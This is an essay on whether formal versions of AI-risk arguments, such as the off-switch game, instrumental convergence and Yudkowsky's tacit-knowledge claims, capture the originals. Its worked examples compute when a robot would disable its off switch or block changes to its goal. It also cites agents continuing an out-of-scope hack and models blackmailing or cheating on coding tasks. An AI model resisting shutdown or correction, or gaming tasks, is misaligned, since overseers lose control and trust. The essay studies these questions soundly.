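# Do formal versions of AI alignment arguments capture the original argument or replace it with a weaker one?

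## What it means to formalize an argument about AI risk

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern concern back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A misaligned system pursues some other purpose. Großmann's recent example is a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents continued an attack even though their own messages described it as outside the intended task. One message read, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

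Most of the early arguments that advanced AI would be hard to control appeared in essays, parables and forum posts, partly because universities took little interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, wrote largely for the web. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Peer review was also slow, while writers could get detailed replies quickly on the discussion site LessWrong and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists web forums and forecasting among the four main sites of the community's intellectual life. Researchers also had little to experiment on. The machines discussed in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and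 colleagues, 2015), for example, did not yet exist. An essayist can develop an argument about such machines at length without settling what "goal" or "powerful" means.

Formalizing an argument about AI risk means restating it so that the meanings of its terms and the steps in its reasoning are fixed. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have tried this with several of the best-known arguments. The people who first made the informal arguments have often replied that the result is a different argument. A formalization is faithful if it keeps the premises and conclusion on which the informal argument depends, and much of the disagreement is about whether a particular formalization does this.

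### Three kinds of formal statement

Philosophers usually formalize an argument by writing it as numbered premises. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. This format makes it clear what the conclusion depends on, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a specific premise. But numbering the premises doesn't make their wording more precise, so two readers can both accept the premise about extreme power while picturing quite different machines. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, leaves less room for such differences. He uses six premises, sets a deadline of 2070, defines the systems he has in mind and, for one premise, sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage. He also assigns a probability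 to each premise.

A mathematical model replaces the words of an argument with a set of actions, a probability for each event and a number for each outcome. A theorem about the model holds for everything that satisfies its assumptions, and nobody can reasonably dispute the inference. But the theorem doesn't establish whether any real machine satisfies those assumptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, observed that the debate over switching off a misbehaving AI had relied largely on informal arguments, and built a game to check them. The game has one human, one robot and a single decision. They name some of what they left out, including a penalty for disabling the switch, a second human, and any doubt the human has about what the robot plans to do.

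A forecast with a resolution rule specifies what observation will settle it and by what date. An example is "By the end of 2028 a household robot will disable its own off switch in a published test." Such a forecast contains no reasons, so two people can give it the same probability on opposite grounds, and it could come true simply because of bad wiring. Carlsmith defined his terms but did not think his premises were precise enough to forecast in the way prediction markets require. He encouraged others to sharpen them, but warned that an overly precise version can artificially narrow the range of scenarios under discussion.

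### The robot that fetches the coffee

A short argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how much a formal version has to add. In his 2016 Scientific American essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he argued that a robot instructed only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

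Turning this into a calculation requires a utility function, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) defines as a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The robot in the standard model takes the action with the highest expected utility.

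Let delivered coffee be worth 1. There is a 0.1 chance that someone presses the off switch on the way, and disabling the switch beforehand costs 0.01. If a shutdown is worth nothing, leaving the switch alone yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Disabling it yields 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so the robot disables it. Now change one number, the score for obeying a shutdown:

| Score for obeying a shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Choice |
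|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | disable |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | either |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | leave alone |

If being switched off scores 1, the conclusion reverses. Even with a score of 0, it depends on the other figures, because disabling the switch raises the robot's expected score only when the chance of a press is greater than the penalty for disabling it. If the chance of a press were 0.005, the robot would leave the switch alone, for an expected score of 0.995.

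*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) suggests scoring shutdown as highly as success. It would adjust an AI's utility function so that the AI scores its own destruction no lower than carrying on, and so has no reason to tamper with the detonator. Soares and his co-authors later stated the general point as two theorems. The first concerns an action that slightly lowers the agent's score but makes a press of the shutdown button less likely. The agent takes that action if the score for shutdown is below a certain threshold. With the coffee figures, that threshold is 0.9, the middle row of the table. The second theorem covers shutdown scores so high that the agent works to get the button pressed. If provoking a press also lowers the coffee robot's score by 0.01, this starts at a shutdown score of about 1.01. The designer therefore has to choose a score between 0.9 and 1.01. Setting it too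 high could be worse than setting it too low because, as Soares and colleagues point out, a machine that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

Russell also co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, which formalizes a different case. Its robot aims for whatever the human values but is uncertain what that is. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the human and 0.1 that it is worth −1, perhaps because a doctor has forbidden caffeine. Fetching it without asking has an expected utility of 0.8. Proposing the errand and waiting for a human who knows the answer to allow it or press the switch has an expected utility of 0.9, because the human stops the bad errand, which then yields 0 instead of −1. The robot therefore keeps its switch. But if the human decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting also yields 0.8 and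 is no better than going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar pattern using a different model. In that model, the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but with a less rational human it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

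Russell's essay makes clear which of these cases he means. He describes the coffee robot as a machine with a fixed purpose, then recommends machines that are uncertain about what people value. The saying alone doesn't specify the case, so someone who knew only the saying could formalize it carefully and still pick the wrong one.

### Four ways to miss

A formal version of an argument can claim more than the argument needs. Russell told *Vanity Fair* that a machine has a reason to preserve itself given "any goal whatsoever". Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, quoted the remark back at him in a 2019 public comment thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. (Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on.) If the remark is written as a premise about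 every goal, a single counterexample refutes it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) describes a system whose goal is to be shut down, and which will press its own off button if it can reach it. *The shutdown problem* makes the weaker claim that many goals give an agent reason to prevent shutdown. That is enough to support the worry, though critics who attack "any" are responding to Russell's own wording.

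The arithmetic in the table has the opposite problem of being too weak. It covers one robot with one errand, which is no cause for alarm. The original argument was about most goals, and it also included an inference from what would be useful to machines to what they will do. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds that inference in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom holds that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even if a theorem proved that those means are useful for every goal on a very long list, the inference would still need a defence.

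Sometimes the formal version is correct but concerns a different subject from the original argument. In the 2019 thread, Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states with known probabilities and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from coffee, a human may switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch the agent off. This agrees with the arithmetic above when disabling carries no penalty. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected that people would retaliate, so killing them would rarely be optimal. LeCun asked who would build such a machine without safeguards, comparing it to a car without brakes. Russell answered that changing the numbers in a sum does not refute the sum.

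LeCun and Russell both had a point, since LeCun was talking about what engineers will build and Russell about what is optimal in a world he had specified. But Russell had a narrower target. LeCun and Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. One model in which dangerous behaviour arises from a harmless errand is enough to show that nobody has to build the drive in, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is likely. Whether the toy model addresses the right question depends on which of those two claims it is meant to support.

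Finally, a formal version may capture only one of several independent routes to the conclusion. If the coffee robot scores 1 for obeying a shutdown, it leaves the switch alone. But suppose there is also a 0.1 chance that its programmers will change its goal from coffee to tea, which its present utility function values at 0. Its expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the programmers alone and 0.99 if it blocks them at a cost of 0.01. This is the same calculation as before, and changing the shutdown score does not affect it, so the robot still has a reason to block its programmers.

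The same thing happens with arguments for catastrophe as a whole. Carlsmith accepts that disaster could happen even if some of his six premises are false, so he treats his estimate as a lower bound. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* offers five premises in answer to a request from the philosopher David Chalmers, but opens with the caution that people's actual reason for expecting ruin is a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person.) If so, refuting one premise should lower a believer's confidence without settling the question. However, this defense is only as strong as the other routes to the conclusion, and someone has to be able to name them.

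### Exact statement and testability

Critics of informal arguments often ask that an argument be stated exactly and that events be able to refute it, but meeting one demand doesn't meet the other. Russell's toy model is exact, yet no event could count against it. If a real coffee robot left its off switch alone for twenty years, that would show only that the robot or its surroundings did not match the model's assumptions. Russell acknowledged this when he called his point "a simple mathematical observation".

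A loosely stated claim can still be plainly wrong. Russell recalls in a 2016 essay that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction, and working reactors followed within a decade. Everyone could see that Rutherford had been mistaken, even though he had given no premises, date or threshold.

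A loosely stated argument is harder to test when the event is less dramatic. LeCun wrote in the 2019 debate that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. As an example of people correcting an objective once problems appear, he said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs some years earlier. Russell took the same episode as proof of his own view, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Neither had said beforehand what would count as a failure of foresight, so each could treat the episode as support for his view.

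Großmann finds this problem in the word "misalignment". Unless someone fixes the relevant intention before the outcome, almost any harm can be called unintended afterwards, and the claim that a system is misaligned becomes hard to falsify. He proposes judging a system against a target set in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time. His proposal concerns timing more than precision, because even a very precise definition provides no test if its user picks the target after seeing the result.

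Carlsmith's six premises fall somewhere in between. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. He thought the overall question, whether humans will have permanently lost power to AI by then, was less ambiguous than the steps leading to it. People in 2070 should be able to answer that question, but they may still disagree about his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive.

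## The case that the insight is tacit and formal versions test a different claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that he could have been more exact about some of the ideas that matter most to him, but anyone who formalizes an argument assumes that its author could have been. In September 2021, he and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo held a long text conversation about why Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to be so dangerous. Ngo asked him what a human's utility function is defined over, the kind of question a formalizer has to settle early on. Yudkowsky answered that to hold the concept as he does, a person would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe".

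If Yudkowsky's insight is tacit, a critic could refute every premise in a formal version of his argument without addressing his reasons for believing the conclusion. Many experts cannot put their knowledge into words, so the claim isn't absurd. But it would also be convenient for someone whose argument had failed.

### The homework

Yudkowsky suggested an exercise in which a teacher describes an agent, possibly a human, whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility. The student then works out how to pump money from that agent, or how to offer it money it would pass up. He recommended doing this "a few dozen times".

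A money pump is a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent poorer, even though the agent accepts each one. Suppose a commuter will pay £1 each time to swap a bus ticket for a train ticket, the train ticket for a taxi voucher, and the taxi voucher for a bus ticket. After three trades he has a bus ticket again and is £3 poorer.

A definition would be enough to teach that case. Cases are harder when the student has to decide whether the loss is real. If it started raining before the commuter bought the taxi voucher and stopped before he gave it up, he may have got what he wanted each time. Ngo raised such a case, an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might see honour as helping the agent steer through time towards some outcome. Ngo objected that people often don't think of their principles that way, such as the instinct not to kill.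 Yudkowsky put this down to people's poor insight into their own minds. He said that he could look at a piece of behaviour for a few seconds and see how it steers towards an outcome, whereas others see this only when someone is consciously reasoning about consequences.

He claims, then, to have a skill of recognizing where a concept applies. He doesn't object to formal concepts. Expected utility is one, and he told Ngo that "you actually do lose something" by replacing it with a plain phrase like "navigating a path through time". He also recommended stating implicit premises out loud, and had asked for many careful wording changes in Ngo's summaries of their talks. But he thinks a student can learn the formula or the plain phrase and still not see where it applies. Most people he argues with in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, seemed to him never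 to have used a generalization that correctly covers cases nobody had in mind at the start. He thought they therefore heard his claims much as they would hear someone blaming capitalism for everything. He said that using such generalizations "is a lot of how I know what I know", and that trying to convey this source of his knowledge "feels doomed".

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, recognized what Yudkowsky was describing and said he relied on it heavily. He had no quick way to convey it either, but for practice he suggested taking courses in physics and economics and then looking for uses of their ideas that don't resemble the ones already taught. His testimony makes it less likely that the skill is peculiar to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that the skill gives right answers about AI.

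### Knowledge of what cannot work

Adam Shimi, also an alignment researcher, went through Yudkowsky's writing to work out what this "deep knowledge" might be. He reads it as a highly compressed causal explanation of which kinds of hypothesis turn out to be right. In his example, a customer who has enjoyed the same restaurant dish twenty times expects to enjoy it again but has no idea what will happen if the cook leaves, while someone who knows what makes the dish good can say whether a new cook will matter.

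According to Shimi, an explanation of this kind mostly rules out what cannot work and rarely predicts exactly what will happen. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the blueprint, because the laws of thermodynamics forbid every such machine. The physicist would be more likely to listen if the inventor explained how the machine gets around those laws. Shimi thinks Yudkowsky treats proposals for making AI safe in the same way, and that a clever adjustment has almost no chance of persuading him unless it addresses the underlying obstacle. This would also explain why Yudkowsky resisted when Ngo then asked him for successful predictions.

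The comparison is a problem for the view that such knowledge is hard to state, because the laws of thermodynamics are among the most exactly stated in science. An inventor can look up which law the machine would break. Shimi answers that the deep knowledge lies behind the famous theories. He at first took general relativity to be Yudkowsky's example of it, but then decided that Yudkowsky meant whatever had allowed Einstein to pick that theory from a vast number of possible ones before the experimental tests.

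One reader objected that Einstein had spent over a year on a wrong track, and that his failure to fit Mercury's observed orbit helped bring him back. Shimi conceded that Yudkowsky probably overstates the case, but maintained that Einstein had still narrowed the search enormously. If both are right, the example supports the more modest claim that Einstein's judgement left him with a few candidates, and that he needed calculation and an observation to choose among them.

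### The security expert who cannot write the manual

Yudkowsky had described a similar skill four years earlier. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which Coral, a computer security professional, tries to explain to Amber, a philanthropist, how good security experts think. Coral calls this way of thinking "security mindset", a term she borrows from the security expert Bruce Schneier, and warns that it is "not entirely effable".

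Coral's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer imagines someone stealing the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places helps less than it seems, because an attacker who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can calculate from the password but nobody can feasibly reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user types and compares it with the stored hash, so it doesn't need to keep passwords that a thief could read and use.

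Coral explains that the paranoid programmer blocks attacks he has imagined, while the better expert removes assumptions that might be mistaken. But she expects that many people will understand every word of this and still be no better at security, and she knows of no "simple instruction manuals for becoming Bruce Schneier".

The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that outsiders cannot easily tell who has the skill. Coral cites a paradox she attributes to the investor Paul Graham. People with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but most chief executives lack it and so cannot tell whom to hire. Companies looking for a security adviser have the same problem. If the paradox also holds for alignment, readers who find Yudkowsky unconvincing may lack the skill to judge him. However, anyone who accepts this has a reason to discount almost any critic.

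Amber asks how a person could train the skill. Coral suggests, without much confidence, writing down the story of why the system is safe, listing the factual assumptions behind it, and asking whether one really believes each of them. She wants assumptions like "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion tries", rather than "Nobody can guess the password", which only states what the designer hopes for. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as an item picked at random from about 1.1 quadrillion, so a trillion tries would succeed about once in 1,100 cases.

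She then splits the limit on tries into three further assumptions. The system accepts at most one try per second on each connection, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections. Together, these allow about 780 billion tries, which is within the limit. With a million connections, the attacker would get about 2.6 trillion tries, which would exceed the assumed limit.

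This is a small formalization, and Yudkowsky recommends it as training for a skill that he says nobody can fully put into words. Amber's clumsy attempts partly support him, since choosing the right assumptions takes some of the judgement that the exercise is supposed to teach. But once the assumptions are written down, anyone with a calculator can check them. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky says he is trying to do something similar for AI by replacing "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with statements about what a training process can and cannot produce.

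Security experts also face tests that don't depend on another expert's good taste. One reader of the sequel proposed building an isolated copy of a system and paying people to break it. Another described a developer at a medical equipment company who became its head of security, hired consultants, and went to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge the consultants' work. On that account, a company can get around Graham's paradox, though it takes time and money.

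### Three reasons for leaving something unsaid

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this sort tacit, meaning that we can know more than we can tell. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how. Polanyi also held that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable. The sociologist Harry Collins prefers a plainer version, that marks on a page mean nothing until someone interprets them. Theorems need interpretation too, since someone has to judge whether a real machine fits the model.

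Collins's first paper, in 1974, was about how scientists learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He thought this was more like learning a language than gathering separate pieces of information. Newcomers needed contact with successful builders to learn what they knew. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that he had originally treated three kinds of tacit knowledge as one, and that they usually occur together in practice.

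Collins calls relational tacit knowledge "tacit for no deep reason". The people who have it may be keeping it secret or may not realize what a newcomer needs to know, but they could write it down, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in riding a bicycle, and Collins thinks science can in principle explain this too. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and he sees no way of making it explicit for the foreseeable future. In his example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough depends on standards that people share. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) explains the idea as knowledge located in society, whose members' brains connect somewhat as the neurons in one brain do.

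Judgement about AI alignment has little to do with the body. A good part of it looks relational, meaning that it could be written down but hasn't been, for practical reasons. In a later exchange with Ngo about what standards to apply to different kinds of theory, Yudkowsky said that a proper answer would take a series of essays that he did not have time to write.

Yudkowsky had also complained, in his conversation with Ngo, that people summarizing him treat as central whatever point an earlier opponent got stuck on. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences". An author argues at length for whatever one reader doubted and leaves out what seemed obvious to them both. A formalizer who relies on the author's essays will then choose the wrong premises. The author can fairly reply "That is not my argument", but must also supply what was missing.

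Some of the knowledge may take practice to acquire, however much Yudkowsky writes. Ngo doubted that the proposed essays would help much, and cited Yudkowsky's own comment that when he wrote his earlier essays, he had not realized that the big problem was figuring out how to practise the way of thinking. But needing practice does not make the knowledge private, because people can publish exercises as well as theory. Mathematics textbooks contain hundreds of problems because reading a definition is rarely enough.

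Some of the knowledge may also be collective. Deciding whether a new case falls under an old generalization could depend on a sense of fit that people pick up by arguing with each other for years. Newcomers would then have to learn it inside the group, and the group would also decide who had learned it. Yudkowsky's feeling that he can't convey his knowledge doesn't settle which kind it is, since, as Collins points out, all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them.

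### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky doesn't lay his position out in steps, and might well disown a version that does. As an argument against formal criticism, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Some people have knowledge that shows in their judgement but that they cannot put fully into words.
2. Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues have knowledge of this kind about advanced AI.
3. A formal version of their argument leaves that knowledge out.
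4. So refuting the formal version leaves their actual argument untouched.

The first premise, that experts can know things they can't put into words, is true. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked the nurses how, they couldn't at first say.

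The second premise provoked the sharpest reaction. A commenter on Shimi's essay was bothered that Yudkowsky kept telling people that they couldn't understand until they had done the homework, that he had done it, and that he couldn't tell them what it was. The commenter thought this amounted to "Trust me". If Einstein had announced the conclusions of special relativity in 1906 but refused to show the derivation, people could reasonably have moved a little towards his view because he was clever and had thought hard about the subject, but only a little. The commenter added that scientists publish their homework so that others can look for mistakes in it.

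Shimi said he had reacted the same way, which was why he had spent so long rereading Yudkowsky. He came away convinced that Yudkowsky had spent thirteen years trying in good faith to explain the idea. He also thought outsiders could partly check it. They would first need to identify which successful hypotheses the supposed deep knowledge compresses. They could then see whether those hypotheses follow from it, and whether it rules out a good share of the possibilities when applied to a different problem. Shimi admitted that this is a lot of work and that people might reasonably decline to do it.

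These checks are better than nothing, but the checker has to extract the principle from Yudkowsky's essays and parables before testing it, and Shimi himself got it wrong the first time. Another commenter was uneasy that passages that had once seemed to be about making predictions now seemed to be about ruling things out. This reminded the commenter of how believers reinterpret the Bible, and Shimi agreed that the writing needs that sort of interpretation. So if a check fails, a defender can always say that the checker misread the text. Yudkowsky could prevent this by confirming a particular statement of the principle before anyone tests it.

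Ngo also argued, it seems rightly, that outsiders who don't have time to absorb Yudkowsky's intuitions need some other evidence that those intuitions are reliable. Yudkowsky may be entitled to trust them himself, but it isn't false modesty for others to ask for that evidence.

### When to trust an intuition

Psychologists have studied what that other evidence might be. Daniel Kahneman, who documented the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions work, expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, which takes practice and good feedback.

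Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The experts Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician had frequent hunches about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid, and he tested them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his hunches come true.

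Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. In MIRI's first security dialogue, Amber asks how Coral knows she isn't deluded about her ability. Coral mostly warns against excessive modesty. She advises readers who think they can feel the difference between deep and shallow ideas to try producing some deep ones. That may be good advice for a student, but the feeling is weak evidence of skill.

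Whether alignment meets the two conditions depends on the task. The money-pump homework meets them quite well, since a student either finds the losing trades or doesn't. Finding flaws in a proposed safety design also meets them fairly well. Kahneman and Klein observe that weaker chess players can see the point of a star's move they would never have found themselves, once someone explains it. An alignment researcher who spots a flaw should likewise be able to explain it to others.

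Nobody has yet seen a machine far more capable than any human, so nobody has been able to check their predictions of what one would do. Yudkowsky expects that losing control of a sufficiently smart system would mean total defeat, which would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Incidents like the OpenAI and Hugging Face attack do provide feedback about present systems, but people disagree about whether those lessons carry over to much stronger ones. Someone could therefore be excellent at taking apart safety proposals and no better than anyone else at forecasting what such a machine would do. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals.

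Yudkowsky has a possible answer to this. He told Ngo that a very simple pattern can generalize across weak similarities, and that human planning works far outside the conditions in which it evolved because the coherence underneath it is simple. On this view, his confidence comes from the simplicity of the principle, so he doesn't need feedback from a long series of superintelligent machines. But the simpler a principle is, the easier it should be to write down. Only the judgement that some future machine is an instance of it would remain tacit, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to that kind of recognition.

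### What a formal version leaves out

The third premise, that a formal version leaves the knowledge out, is true of only some formal versions. The nurses are the clearest counterexample. Interviewers took them through specific incidents and identified the cues they had been using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and wrote a training programme that many other units adopted. This formalization was faithful, and it included more than the nurses could state at first.

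Something similar might work for alignment. An interviewer could go through proposals Yudkowsky has rejected and ask him what he noticed in each. He suggested something close to this when he told Ngo that their conversation had become too general and that it would be better to start from specific ideas and "shoot those down specifically".

A formal version can also leave out error rather than insight. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they were more consistent. Goldberg could establish this only because he had independent diagnoses for 861 patients, and no comparable data exist for superintelligent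 machines. Still, we can't assume that whatever a formal version leaves out would have made the argument better.

The conclusion in the fourth step holds for the TEA laser. If a laboratory follows the published instructions and gets no beam, that is evidence against the instructions but not against the laser, because other people can see it working. Alignment judgement has no comparable demonstration, so although refuting the formal version may not refute the tacit knowledge, outsiders have no independent sign that the knowledge exists.

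A refutation usually identifies a particular assumption that the argument's originator can respond to. The coffee robot, for example, behaves acceptably only if its shutdown score falls within a narrow range. Someone with a practised sense of how such systems fail might say that no real training process would land in that range. That would be a useful reply, and others could investigate whether it is true. If the person can say only that the model misses the point, the critic has no reason to withdraw the result.

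In one case in the 2021 conversation, spelling out a premise revealed something important. Yudkowsky told Ngo that in older debates he had focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable, and had overlooked the possibility that AI would advance quickly just through much more computing power. He said his argument was correct about its own subject, but other things were also true and happened first. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky answered "Sure" when Ngo said that this premise turned a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect argument.

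## The case that an argument without an exact statement cannot be tested

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and one of its premises went unstated for thirteen years until Ngo found it. Critics of informal arguments see this as typical. They argue that if nobody has to write an argument out in full, its gaps stay hidden until events expose them, and by then the author can say the argument was about something else.

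### A book without premises

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the bluntest recent version of this complaint. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and hopes to automate all human labour. The book's supporters want companies like Mechanize to stop, so the three have a commercial reason to want the book to be wrong, but readers can check most of their complaints against the book.

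Barnett and colleagues chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they could find "no standard argument to respond to" and thought the book came closest to one. They take its thesis to be that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never lay out premises for this thesis. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter with the main argument for expecting misalignment spends about 800 words on two aliens discussing Earth and over 1,400 on an invented company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink. Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real models in that chapter.

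A parable can convey an idea well, but readers have to guess which of its details matter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to foresee. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain does. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, acts directly on every connection. This objection is serious if the argument depends on the comparison with evolution but hardly matters if the comparison is only an illustration, and a critic can't tell from the parable alone which is the case.

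The book's online appendix lists evidence from real systems, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases fit their theory that AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human. Neither side had said beforehand which behaviours would count as alien, so both can cite the same cases as support.

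Friendly behaviour raises a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that someone who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison supports their reply less than they suppose, because we have long experience of how people who bring cookies go on to behave, but no such experience with very powerful AIs.

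Barnett and colleagues' most damaging charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor that machines this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet have consistently maintained that their theories fit whatever happened. The two may be reinterpreting their old claims, or the claims may always have been vague enough to fit anything. Barnett and colleagues think "the result is the same" either way.

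Their case is in some tension with their remark that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although this is what the theory would "most naturally predict". If that observation counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. They could answer that they are testing the natural reading, and that the theory's authors always retreat to another reading.

### What expected utility theory has predicted

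Ngo, a more sympathetic critic, agreed with Yudkowsky that a machine highly effective at steering towards outcomes would be dangerous. In their 2021 conversation, soon after the homework remark, they spent most of an hour discussing whether expected utility theory had ever predicted anything.

Ngo began by asking whether expected utility theory's successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, since natural selection had trained creatures to run around the savanna and they had gone to the moon. Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that these are rare because the theory's deep predictions coincide with shallow ones that people had already made. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He said no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this,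 though a sceptic will say everyone already knew it. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities likelier than others, and combine the two when they act. It also predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the person will look for another.

Ngo said that any theory can fit what people already know. Yudkowsky disagreed, because fitting known facts counts only if they really follow from the theory, though a careless person can "derive" anything from anything. Ngo replied that an outsider could not judge whether they do. When a theory fits existing data well, people often greatly overestimate how much the data favour it. Scientists guard against this by stating predictions before anyone knows the outcome, and Ngo thought this was "approximately the only reliable way to avoid it". He said that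 smarter people than either of them had been badly wrong about how well a theory fitted old data.

Yudkowsky asked what such a simple theory could predict that no other theory would. He said that there are only two major data points about general intelligence, natural selection and humans, and that people have already seen the results of both. He argued that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. To Ngo, having so few data points made it seem a major omission that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them. He said he could have understood if Yudkowsky had called this a significant weakness. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but suggested that this was too much to expect.

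Ngo's position seems stronger here. Yudkowsky's examples are true, but they give little support to the disputed step, which is that a very capable AI will pursue its goals so consistently that people cannot correct it, because someone who thinks minds are bundles of loosely connected habits also expects people to look for loopholes in regulations. A useful test needs a case where the two views lead to different predictions. Suppose an animal will give up two berries for a nut and two nuts for a fish. If it is maximizing a consistent score for small amounts of food, it should give up about four berries for a fish, and a researcher could record that prediction before observing the trade. But the researcher would first have to decide that the score covers only food and not, for example, the effort of carrying a fish. Ngo's original question was about this choice of what a utility function is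 defined over.

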